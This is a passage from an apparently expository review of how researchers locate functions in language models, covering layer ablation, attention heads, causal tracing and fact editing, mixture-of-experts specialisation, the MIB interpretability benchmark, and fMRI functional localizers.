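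Song and colleagues scored each of the other tasks with only one method. Drops in the table are fractions of all questions, so a drop of 0.3 means 30 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Layers whose removal cost most | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the sensible continuation) | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | Early | 0.3 |
| MathQA (multiple-choice maths) | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | Early, some middle | 0.06 |
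| Key-value retrieval (look up a stored pair) | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | First few | 0.8 |
| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | Likelihood | First two, some middle | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | Qwen3-8B | Generation | 6, 23 and 35, among others | Over 0.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | Generation | Early and middle | 0.6 or more |

Song and colleagues conclude from results like these that knowledge and retrieval are located in shallow layers and that reasoning depends on deeper ones. The table isn't enough to establish this, because every knowledge and retrieval task used likelihood scoring, whereas GSM8K used generation. Their MMLU experiment shows that changing the scoring method alone can produce this contrast. MathQA is the closest to a control because it tests maths with likelihood scoring. The damage on MathQA extended into the middle layers, which favours their conclusion,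 but it was small.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B also don't fit well with the idea that deep layers do the reasoning, because its GSM8K score was most sensitive to removing early and middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, one of the most damaging layers to remove was layer 35, the last in the network. Song and colleagues removed its attention heads one at a time and found that removing any of a few heads lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. They call those few reasoning heads. But a model may need its final layer to write any text at all. To show that these heads serve reasoning, researchers would have to remove them and find that the model still writes well on tasks that need no reasoning.

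Song and colleagues also examined a distilled model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It started from a higher GSM8K score and withstood the loss of deep layers slightly better, but it was still vulnerable to losing early and middle layers. Removing single heads changed its accuracy by about 3 points at layer 12, 1.5 at layer 18 and 0.8 at layer 30. The last two changes are small and may be noise.

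Song and colleagues then replaced a single attention output matrix in the distilled model with the original model's. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points for early and middle layers and hardly at all for late ones. When they replaced matrices cumulatively from the bottom, the first few replacements lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, and the score approached the original Llama's as the replacements continued. They read this as evidence that the shallow layers are critical for the distilled reasoning ability. Some of the loss may come from mixing the two models, since the upper layers had adapted to lower layers that had been replaced.

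### What the second half of the network contributes

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones or only make small adjustments to the prediction. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 70B and ten random GSM8K problems.

They first measured the relative size of each block's total contribution, $c^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$, by dividing its length by the length of the stream that enters the block. This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, falls sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. The direction of the contributions changes at the same point. In most of the first half, they tend to point against the stream, which suggests that blocks are erasing features. After the midpoint, they tend to point along it, which suggests that blocks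 are strengthening features already there.

Length is a crude measure of importance, since a short vector in the right direction can decide between two tokens. Csordás and colleagues therefore skipped each block $s$ in turn and measured how much the contribution of every later block $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\lVert c^{(l)} - \bar{c}^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert c^{(l)} \rVert}$$

where $\bar{c}^{(l)}$ is the contribution with block $s$ missing. A value near zero means that block $l$ does nearly the same thing with or without block $s$. Skipping blocks in the first half changed later contributions considerably, while skipping blocks in the second half changed them much less. But the late blocks were about as important as the early ones for the current token's prediction. They seem to do work that matters without depending much on each other.

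A variant of this experiment skipped a block only at the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect only at the tokens that followed. Skipping blocks in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few blocks at the very top. If late blocks computed intermediate results that the model needed again later in the text, skipping them should have had some effect on the later tokens.

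This result is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that removing late layers can ruin a written GSM8K solution, because Csordás and colleagues kept the text fixed. In their experiment, a late layer could affect later tokens only through the internal states that attention passes along. When a model writes its own solution, a late layer also affects later tokens by helping to choose the next word. So a layer that only refines the current prediction can still be essential when the model writes out a solution.

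Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more of the network. They computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, for maths problems at several levels of difficulty and for questions that chain together several facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. Niu and colleagues' objection to the expected layer also applies to this score, because it is an average of layer numbers. There were also only 20 examples per level. A second method gave a similar result for arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's state at one layer with an average, uninformative state to find out how long the network keeps using that token. All the tokens of a sum mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation didn't extend into deeper layers. The result was less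 clear for a question that required two facts.

The most useful experiment for layer-based mapping compares models of different depths. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. A function's relative depth is therefore a better guide to its location in another model than its layer number, at least within this family. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. The maps are imperfect, though, and the part of the larger model's states that they fail to predict could contain a new computation.

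One model, MoEUT, departed from the pattern. It reuses the same weights at successive layers, so anything it learns for an early layer is also available in later ones. Csordás and colleagues trained a 244-million-parameter MoEUT and ordinary transformers on maths problems, to predict either the whole text or only the answers. In the four examples they examined, MoEUT used more of its depth than the ordinary transformers did, and how much it used seemed to depend more on the problem. The ordinary transformers also used more of their layers on the answer when they were trained to predict only the answers. A fixed depth of processing is therefore not inevitable in transformers, and the training objective probably contributes to it.

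Using more layers didn't reliably lead to better answers. On unusually long multiplication and division problems, MoEUT scored 36% and the ordinary transformer 41% when they had learned to predict the questions. When they hadn't, MoEUT scored 63% and the ordinary transformer 48%.

### Why a removable layer may still do something

It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that if removing a layer does little, the layer does little. Transformers are built in a way that makes this inference unreliable. Take two blocks that compute functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. In a plain stack, the output is $f_2(f_1(h))$, and without the first block, $f_2$ receives a kind of input that it never met in training. With residual connections, the output is

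$$h + f_1(h) + f_2\big(h + f_1(h)\big)$$

and removing the first block leaves $h + f_2(h)$. The second block still receives $h$, and both still reach the output. Information can pass through or around each block, so a network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ routes from input to output, half of which avoid any given block. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is part of the reason for the robustness they observed, because training can build many short sub-networks that work in parallel and contribute to the same prediction.

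Layers that contribute in parallel can each add something different. Lad and colleagues compared what feed-forward networks in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B add to the residual stream before and after a layer swap. In the layers they assign to prediction ensembling, a relocated feed-forward network added much the same vector as usual, and this vector had little in common with what its neighbours added. These networks look specialised, yet the model tolerates the loss of any one of the blocks that contain them. This may be because their different contributions support the same prediction, so the rest are enough when one is missing.

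The remaining layers can also respond to the loss, which is known as self-repair. Let $c_k$ be block $k$'s contribution to the logit of the right answer in the intact model and $c'_k$ its contribution when block $s$ is missing. If the scale of the last normalisation is fixed, the logit falls by

$$c_s - \sum_{k>s} (c'_k - c_k)$$

Suppose block 10 normally adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". If the later blocks together add 2 more than usual when block 10 is removed, the logit falls by only 1, and the experiment understates block 10's normal contribution by two-thirds. Backup heads, which take over from an ablated head, are a documented example of this compensation. The final normalisation can also hide part of the loss, even if the later blocks don't respond. If the removed vector made the stream longer, the normalisation scales up what remains.

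Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, describe a related pattern in intact models. In five of the seven major open-source models they examined, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. If block 13 responds to block 12 by cancelling most of what it adds, then skipping block 12 also removes most of the cancellation, so the skip has little net effect even though both blocks make large changes in the intact model.

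The explanation probably depends on depth. Self-repair requires later blocks to change what they add, and Csordás and colleagues found that blocks in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B change their contributions very little when an earlier block in that half is removed. Robustness there seems to come more from many independent contributions, while self-repair is a better candidate in the first half, where later blocks do change what they add. This isn't conclusive, because even a small change in a block's contribution could compensate specifically for the missing answer.

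Removing several layers at once is a better test of redundancy, because layers that can replace one another can't do so if they are all gone. Csordás and colleagues cite a study in which researchers removed half of a network's layers without significantly lowering its MMLU score, although its maths performance suffered. The MMLU comparison by Song and colleagues raises the question of how the pruned model performs when it has to write its answers.

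Averages can also hide a layer's function. If a layer matters for only one token in a thousand, removing it lowers top-1 agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the model fails completely on that token. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts because a model may need some late layers only rarely. However, a maximum over many tokens can reflect a single unusual one.

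## Assigning functions to attention heads, feed-forward blocks and experts

Skipping a block removes its attention heads and its feed-forward network together, so the result can't show which of them the model needed. Component-based mapping examines these parts one at a time. It can also rule out some functions before any experiment, because heads and feed-forward networks are built differently. Layer-based mapping lacks this advantage when the blocks share one design, as they usually do in a transformer.

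### What each kind of component can do

Attention is the only way for information at one token to reach another. If a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", some attention head must have moved information about "keys" forward. The feed-forward networks at "cabinet" can process that information only after attention has moved it there.

The calculation inside a head has two parts. With $x_i$ for the normalised stream at token $i$, the weight that the head gives to an earlier token $j$ is

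$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $W_Q x_i$ is the query, $W_K x_j$ is the key and $d$ is their length. The head then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at token $i$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ therefore determine where the head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it carries from there. A researcher can study the two separately, and the best-understood type of head has a characteristic pattern in each.

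### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Tamsin Okoro" and later "Tamsin", where each name is one token. A model can predict "Okoro" by looking back at what followed the first "Tamsin", even if this person was not mentioned in its training data. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do this.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Okoro" attends to the token before it and adds information about "Tamsin" to the stream there. The state at "Okoro" now includes the fact that "Tamsin" came just before.
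2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Tamsin" forms a query that matches keys containing "preceded by Tamsin". It attends to "Okoro" and raises the logit of "Okoro".

The induction head needs the previous-token head's output to form the right key, so this mechanism can't exist in a one-layer transformer.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in many models with two scores, measured on random tokens repeated in the same order. Random tokens leave grammar and memorised phrases useless, so repetition is the only cue. For a run of $n$ tokens that appears twice, the prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token in the second run to the token that followed its first occurrence:

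$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} A_{n+i,\;i+1}$$

With 25 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03, and a perfect induction head would score 1. The copying score measures how much the head's output, multiplied directly by the final matrix, raises the logit of the attended token compared with other tokens in the sequence. A head has to do well on both scores, because some heads attend to the right token but lower its logit.

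Researchers refer to particular induction heads by layer and head number, such as heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small. But they define the type by its behaviour, so any transformer with at least two layers could have induction heads. Identifying them therefore involves both component-based and functional-signature mapping. Researchers consider only attention heads, then select among them by scoring their responses to chosen inputs. These scores are continuous, so the number of induction heads in a model depends partly on the researcher's cut-off.

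A head's type can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that learning a task from examples in the prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. Many of these heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning (better prediction later in a text than near its start) in small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

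### Retrieval heads

In 2024, Wu and colleagues described a related type of head in models that handle long texts. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked a question that only this sentence answered. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token, the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies. Fewer than 5% of heads scored well, and masking them damaged the answers far more than masking random heads.

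Song and colleagues studied retrieval by removing heads and measuring the change in accuracy. They had found that LLaMA-1 7B looked up stored key-value pairs less accurately without layer 8 or layer 10, so they removed the heads in those layers one at a time. In layer 8, removing any of several heads lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The pattern in layer 10 was similar but weaker.

These results support the view that a few heads matter more than the rest, but drops of 5 points are modest. Self-repair may have hidden part of the effect. Song and colleagues call these heads retrieval heads because the model performs worse without them, whereas Wu and colleagues use the term for heads that show a particular attention pattern. Showing that the two criteria select the same heads would require applying both to one model.

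A single head may also be too small a unit in some recent models. In Qwen3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values. When Song and colleagues removed the heads of its last layer one at a time, the losses on maths problems were similar for heads in the same group. This suggests that the group may be the better unit for some functions, although each head has its own queries and so need not attend to the same tokens as the others.

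### Feed-forward networks as memories

Facts are harder to assign to a component. The usual starting point is a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, who pointed out that a feed-forward network has the form of a key-value memory. If $k_j$ is the vector of input weights of neuron $j$, $v_j$ its output vector and $f$ the non-linear function, then

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_j f(x \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

Each key in a feed-forward block responds to a pattern in the input, and the stronger the response, the more of the corresponding value is added to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues collected the texts that most strongly activated individual keys in a 16-layer language model. Human annotators found patterns in these texts, mostly shared wording in the lower layers and shared topics in the upper ones. In the upper layers, the token that a value promoted most matched the next word of its key's top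 example far more often than chance, but only a few per cent of the time.

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, uses the term "key" differently from Geva and colleagues, who treat each neuron as one memory entry with its own key. In ROME, a key is a pattern of activations across all the neurons in a feed-forward network, so a fact stored as one entry can be spread over thousands of neurons. Evidence that a network stores a fact in this sense therefore doesn't show that the fact has its own neuron.

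In 2022, Dai and colleagues used an attribution method to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT. Suppressing or amplifying these neurons changed the probability BERT gave to a particular fact. Two later results weaken the claim that individual facts can be traced to specific neurons. Chen and colleagues found that different phrasings of the same fact can be associated with different neurons. In 2024, Niu, Liu and colleagues used the same attribution method to find neurons for grammatical patterns, and reported that changing these neurons usually shifted probabilities without changing the model's top answer.

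### Causal tracing

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a prompt and then restored one internal state at a time. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. Let $P$ be the probability of "Seattle" in the normal run, $P_*$ its probability in the noisy run, and $P_{*,\text{restored}}$ its probability in the noisy run with one state restored. The total effect of the noise is $P - P_*$, and the indirect effect of the restored state is $P_{*,\text{restored}} - P_*$. If the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.4, the total effect is 0.6 and the indirect effect is 0.3. Meng and colleagues calculated the indirect effect for every token and layer, then averaged over many facts.

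On average, the effects were large at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where feed-forward networks contributed most, and at the end of the prompt in the later layers, where attention was more important. To test whether the effect of restoring a state at the subject depended on the feed-forward networks above it, Meng and colleagues restored the state while holding those networks at their noisy values. For states in the lower layers, most of the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the model needs the networks above to turn the subject's name into information about the subject.

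### The dispute over editing

Hase and colleagues found that a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well ROME can edit the fact at that layer. One reply is that the test is unfair because tracing restores the correct answer under noise, whereas an edit writes a false answer under normal conditions. There is therefore little reason to expect the same layers to be best for both.

Hase and colleagues anticipated this by changing the goal of the edit. In Fact Forcing, the version closest to tracing, the weights are edited so that the model produces the correct answer from the noisy subject. Tracing effects then helped predict success, but adding them to a regression that already included the choice of layer explained only a few more percentage points of the variance. The mismatch between the two tasks therefore accounts for only a small part of the original result.

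A better defence is that tracing may find a good region to edit for facts in general, even if it can't identify the best layer for a particular fact, such as one about the Space Needle. That would reconcile two sets of results. Meng and colleagues tried ROME edits at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, and the edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where average tracing effects were also large. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Even so, an engineer could find the best layer without tracing, by trying edits at every layer. These results don't contradict what tracing shows about how information flows during a run, but they do mean that successful editing can't independently confirm that tracing found where a fact is stored.

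Later work made it less plausible that facts are stored in a single place. In 2023, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens and proposed that factual recall happens in three steps. Feed-forward blocks in early layers add many attributes of the subject to the representation of its last token, information about the relation ("is in downtown") moves to the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the relevant attribute. In 2024, Chughtai and colleagues found that several separate mechanisms add to the logit of the correct answer and that none is sufficient alone. Factual recall therefore involves both attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the claim that feed-forward blocks store facts describes at most one stage of it.

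The edits also change less than one would expect from their success rates. Niu, Liu and colleagues found that ROME edits often fail to carry over to a synonym or to the reverse of the edited statement. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not mention it when asked what stands in Paris. Changing the model's response to certain prompts is a weaker result than changing a stored fact.

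### What experts specialise in

Models whose blocks contain experts are called mixture-of-experts models. The router is usually a single matrix $P$, which turns the state $h$ at a token into a score for each expert. The experts with the highest scores, $S$, process the token, and their outputs are added with weights $s_e$:

$$g = Ph, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{e \in S} s_e\, \text{FFN}_e(h)$$

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts not selected for a token contribute exactly zero to its output. Experts are therefore tempting units for localisation, because a researcher can see which ones processed a token without ablating anything. The name "expert" also suggests that they specialise by subject, with one for biology and another for law.

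Studies from before 2025 mostly failed to find experts that specialise by topic. *OpenMoE*, an early open model, had experts that favoured special characters or auxiliary verbs whatever the topic. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) suggests that earlier models had too few experts, between 8 and 32, for finer specialisation to appear. In newer models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, developers found that texts from different domains activate different experts.

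Language also affects routing, to a degree that varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the average routing weight that experts receive on Hebrew and on English text. Before fine-tuning, the difference between the two languages exceeded a set threshold for 56.2% of experts in a Qwen model, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model. These figures average the differences for experts with the same number across all layers, although expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next. Opposite differences could cancel out, so the averages may understate specialisation within individual layers.

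Routing a token to an expert doesn't show how much that expert contributes to the output. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, argues that counting how often each expert is selected tends to confuse subject expertise with regularities of syntax, and that the size of an expert's output is a better guide to its contribution.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, multiplied that size by the routing weight to find the texts on which each expert contributes most. They gave the top 20 texts for each expert to a language model, which wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. A second language model then used the description to distinguish texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts in the layer. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on this test, across hundreds of experts in three models. The descriptions include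 the following.

| Model and expert | Description |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patent and legal citations |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Coordinating words such as "and" and "or" |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets and environments in LaTeX |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Iranian administrative geography |

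Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad topics or token types. Closing a LaTeX bracket is such a task, but some of their other examples, such as patents and Iranian geography, look like narrow topics. The descriptions are also based on the inputs that activate each expert most strongly, and may not fit most of what it processes.

Their quantitative argument also has a weakness. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured how far the tokens that each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers the departure was much greater with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad topics. But merging clusters can't raise this kind of measure, so some increase with finer clusters is almost guaranteed,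 and only its size is informative. The increase isn't strictly guaranteed because their clusterings aren't exactly nested.

They also tested whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect. For 30 OLMoE experts, a language model wrote sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word, but OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, so any active expert with a positive contribution would qualify. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select the expert in 80% of cases. This result is more telling, and confirms that the descriptions predict routing. They didn't remove the experts, so the test doesn't show that the model needs them.

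Herbst and colleagues claim that neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks. They trained probes for 58 concepts, using as few as one neuron per probe. The best single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model usually detected the concept better than the best one in a comparable ordinary model, and the advantage grew as the share of active experts fell. But they searched every expert in every layer for the best result. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and Mixtral has eight, so the wider search could account for some of this trend. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, which removes many difficult comparisons.

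### Routing follows the state, and the state follows many things

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain these patterns without assuming that experts have subjects at all. Because the router is a matrix, two states that are close together must get similar scores:

$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

They derive a tighter version that counts mainly the directions in which states vary, and check it on five models. If biology texts produce similar states, they will go to similar experts, whatever those experts do. But similar routing does not imply similar states. Wang and colleagues call similar states "necessary and sufficient" for similar routing, but their plots include many pairs of tokens with different states and similar scores.

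This account also explains why routing can appear to depend on the word at one layer and on context at another. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated many of the same experts in everyday text and in programming text at the first layer. Fewer of them were shared in later layers, where attention had added more context to the state.

Wang and colleagues then ran written solutions to 30 competition maths problems, produced by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions shared about 60% of their most-used experts both when different models solved the same problem and when the same model solved different problems, so the model that wrote a solution affected routing about as much as the problem did. This is good evidence against experts that specialise in particular mathematical content, but it isn't evidence against some experts being used more for maths in general, since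 every text was about maths.

Routing can even be nearly the same for different topics during part of a run. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. The activation patterns diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question. A map of experts based only on prompts could therefore be wrong about what they do during generation. Wang and colleagues didn't find a comparable overlap in ERNIE-4.5-21B, which isn't a reasoning model.

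During training, developers often add a penalty for uneven use of experts, so that all of them get used. Wang and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified case, that this penalty pushes the router to ignore whatever all the states have in common. If each training batch contains little variety, this common part changes from batch to batch, and the router may fail to learn stable distinctions. How specialised the experts become may therefore depend on how developers assembled the batches as well as on what the model has to learn.

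Two other studies from 2026 suggest that a single expert may be the wrong unit to assign a function to. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) recorded the top expert for colon tokens in each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The top expert at one layer revealed little about how a colon was being used, but the full path across layers visibly differed between colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list or explanation, and colons in clock times.

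*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) instead examines neurons inside experts, testing whether neurons exclusive to one domain are over-represented in some experts. If code accounts for 10% of all such neurons but 30% of those in one expert, that expert has an enrichment of 3 for code. Tokens common to every domain explained part of the overlap between domains, but most of the difference remained when the comparison used only those tokens. Topic and token type both seem to matter, so the older dispute over which one matters rested on a false choice. The evidence doesn't support assigning each expert a single subject.

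### Scoring the methods that find components

Many of these disagreements arise because each study uses its own method and test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on the same models and tasks. It has one track for circuits and another for variables within a model's activations. The tasks are simple arithmetic, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

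In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections between heads and feed-forward networks by importance. The benchmark keeps the top fraction $k$ of them and patches the rest with their values on a different input. With $m$ for the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to the other input, the faithfulness of the circuit $C_k$ is

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

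where $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. To avoid favouring one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues combine the results over many sizes into two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how much a circuit's behavior differs from the model's, including the model's mistakes, so lower is better. Leaving out a head that makes the right answer less likely raises CPR but can worsen CMD.

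A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain the whole network would have a CMD of about 0.75. The benchmark measures faithfulness at $k = 0.5$ and $k = 1$ and draws a straight line between them, so the distance is 1 over the first half and averages 0.5 over the second. Random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75. The last column below shows how well each method separates the true connections from the others in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. A score of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

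| Method | CMD, indirect objects, GPT-2 small | CMD, indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
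| Attribution of whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |

Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs. If $a$ is an activation on the original input and $a'$ its value on the other input, it approximates the effect of replacing one with the other as

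$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This estimate treats $m$ as linear between the two values. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the slope over several steps from one input to the other. This version had the best average scores on both CPR and CMD.

Surprisingly, approximations could beat exact patching. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it was so slow, which may explain part of the difference. Exact patching also measures connections one at a time, which can give a wrong estimate of the effect of changing thousands together. But the learned mask, which evaluates many connections at once, didn't perform best overall either.

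Methods that select whole heads or feed-forward networks did worse than methods that select connections, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections towards size when the component is included. The difference also depends on the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results in which whole-component attribution has a CPR of 1.87 on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, against 1.05 for the method that was best on average. Choosing whole components can therefore work well for finding parts that help with a task, even if it describes the full computation poorly.

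CMD gives very small circuits little weight, because circuits with under 5% of the connections occupy only 5% of the range from 0 to 1. A method could fail completely below 2% and still score about 0.03. Yet small circuits are the ones that would justify calling a function localised. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random at recovering the known connections in a different model (the known-circuit column). These results don't directly conflict, but they show that a method's score for reproducing behaviour in one model can't be taken as its accuracy at finding mechanisms in another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the worse of two circuits of the same size can get the better score. A comparison between circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning depends on the answer.

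In the 2025 shared task, other researchers tried to improve on the original results. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR on some tasks, for example 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, up from 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team resampled the data and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. This often improved CMD slightly, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 it scored 0.45, far worse than the earlier method's 0.14. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. Many entries covered only some of the models, and how much compute the teams used wasn't compared.

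The track for variables tests whether a method can find a specific intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25, without which the answer would be 32 instead of 42. If a researcher has found where a model represents the carry, replacing that value with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should make the model answer 32. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations from a hypothesis about the variable, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe activations without such a hypothesis, did no better than the activations' original coordinates.

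Every method failed to locate the carry itself in Gemma-2 2B and had only slight success in Llama 3.1 8B. The models may add numbers without a carry, or they may represent it in a way that these methods can't find. More flexible methods may not show which explanation is right. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear versions of distributed alignment search improved on the original in several other tasks, but warn that a sufficiently expressive method can learn to produce a variable that the model never used.

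## Choosing units by their activation profile

Engineers designed attention heads, feed-forward networks and experts, but a function that a model learns in training may not fit within their boundaries. In functional-signature mapping, researchers ignore those boundaries and select individual units by their responses. Neuroscientists developed the procedure to study the same functional region in many people, because its coordinates differ from brain to brain.

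### Functional localizers in the brain

Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare brain regions to the Gulf Stream. The point where the current leaves the American coast can move by as much as a hundred kilometres, so oceanographers find the current first, for example by water temperature, instead of measuring at a fixed latitude and longitude. Brain regions also vary in position from person to person. The primary visual cortex lies along the same fold in everyone, but its coordinates differ between people even after researchers align each brain to a standard template.

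Because a region's exact location varies between people, averaging their responses at fixed coordinates mixes the region with its neighbours. Suppose a region responds to faces with a signal of 2.0 and to objects with 0.5, while the tissue next to it responds to both with 1.0. If a given coordinate falls inside the region in half the participants, the averages are 1.5 for faces and 0.75 for objects. The average response to faces is then only twice the response to objects, although within the region it is four times as large in every participant. Saxe and colleagues show a loss of this kind in real data from the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to objects.

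A functional localizer avoids the problem by finding the region in each person separately. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) tested whether this works for language. Participants in a brain scanner read sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", and lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's". Only the sentences have word meanings and grammatical structure, so regions that respond more to the sentences are candidates for processing meaning or structure.

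Regions that respond more to sentences than to non-words could also be responding to attention, since sentences are more interesting. To rule this out, Fedorenko and colleagues ran a second experiment in which participants had to remember the items. Non-words are harder to remember, so extra effort would raise the response to them. A third experiment presented the material in both written and spoken form. The experiments included 37 people in total, and the contrast identified 13 regions, each present in at least 80% of participants. A scan of 15 to 20 minutes was enough to find the regions, which were more selective than those from a standard group analysis of the same data.

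The method still relies partly on anatomy. In *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, a study of children and adults, the researchers started from five large areas of the left hemisphere where the language contrast had shown activation in 220 other adults. Within each area, they kept the 10% of voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) with the strongest contrast in each participant.

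### The dispute over localizers

Saxe and colleagues also defend localizers on statistical grounds. A whole-brain analysis tests tens of thousands of voxels, and the correction needed to control false positives makes small effects hard to detect. Testing a few regions chosen in advance requires much less correction.

A separate localizer also guards against circular evidence. Saxe and colleagues criticise a practice they call "voxel-sniffing", in which a researcher searches near a region for the voxel that best shows the predicted effect and then presents its response as evidence for the effect. With enough voxels, one will show the effect by chance. If the researcher uses one set of data to select voxels and another to measure their responses, the noise that helped a voxel get selected can't also produce the result.

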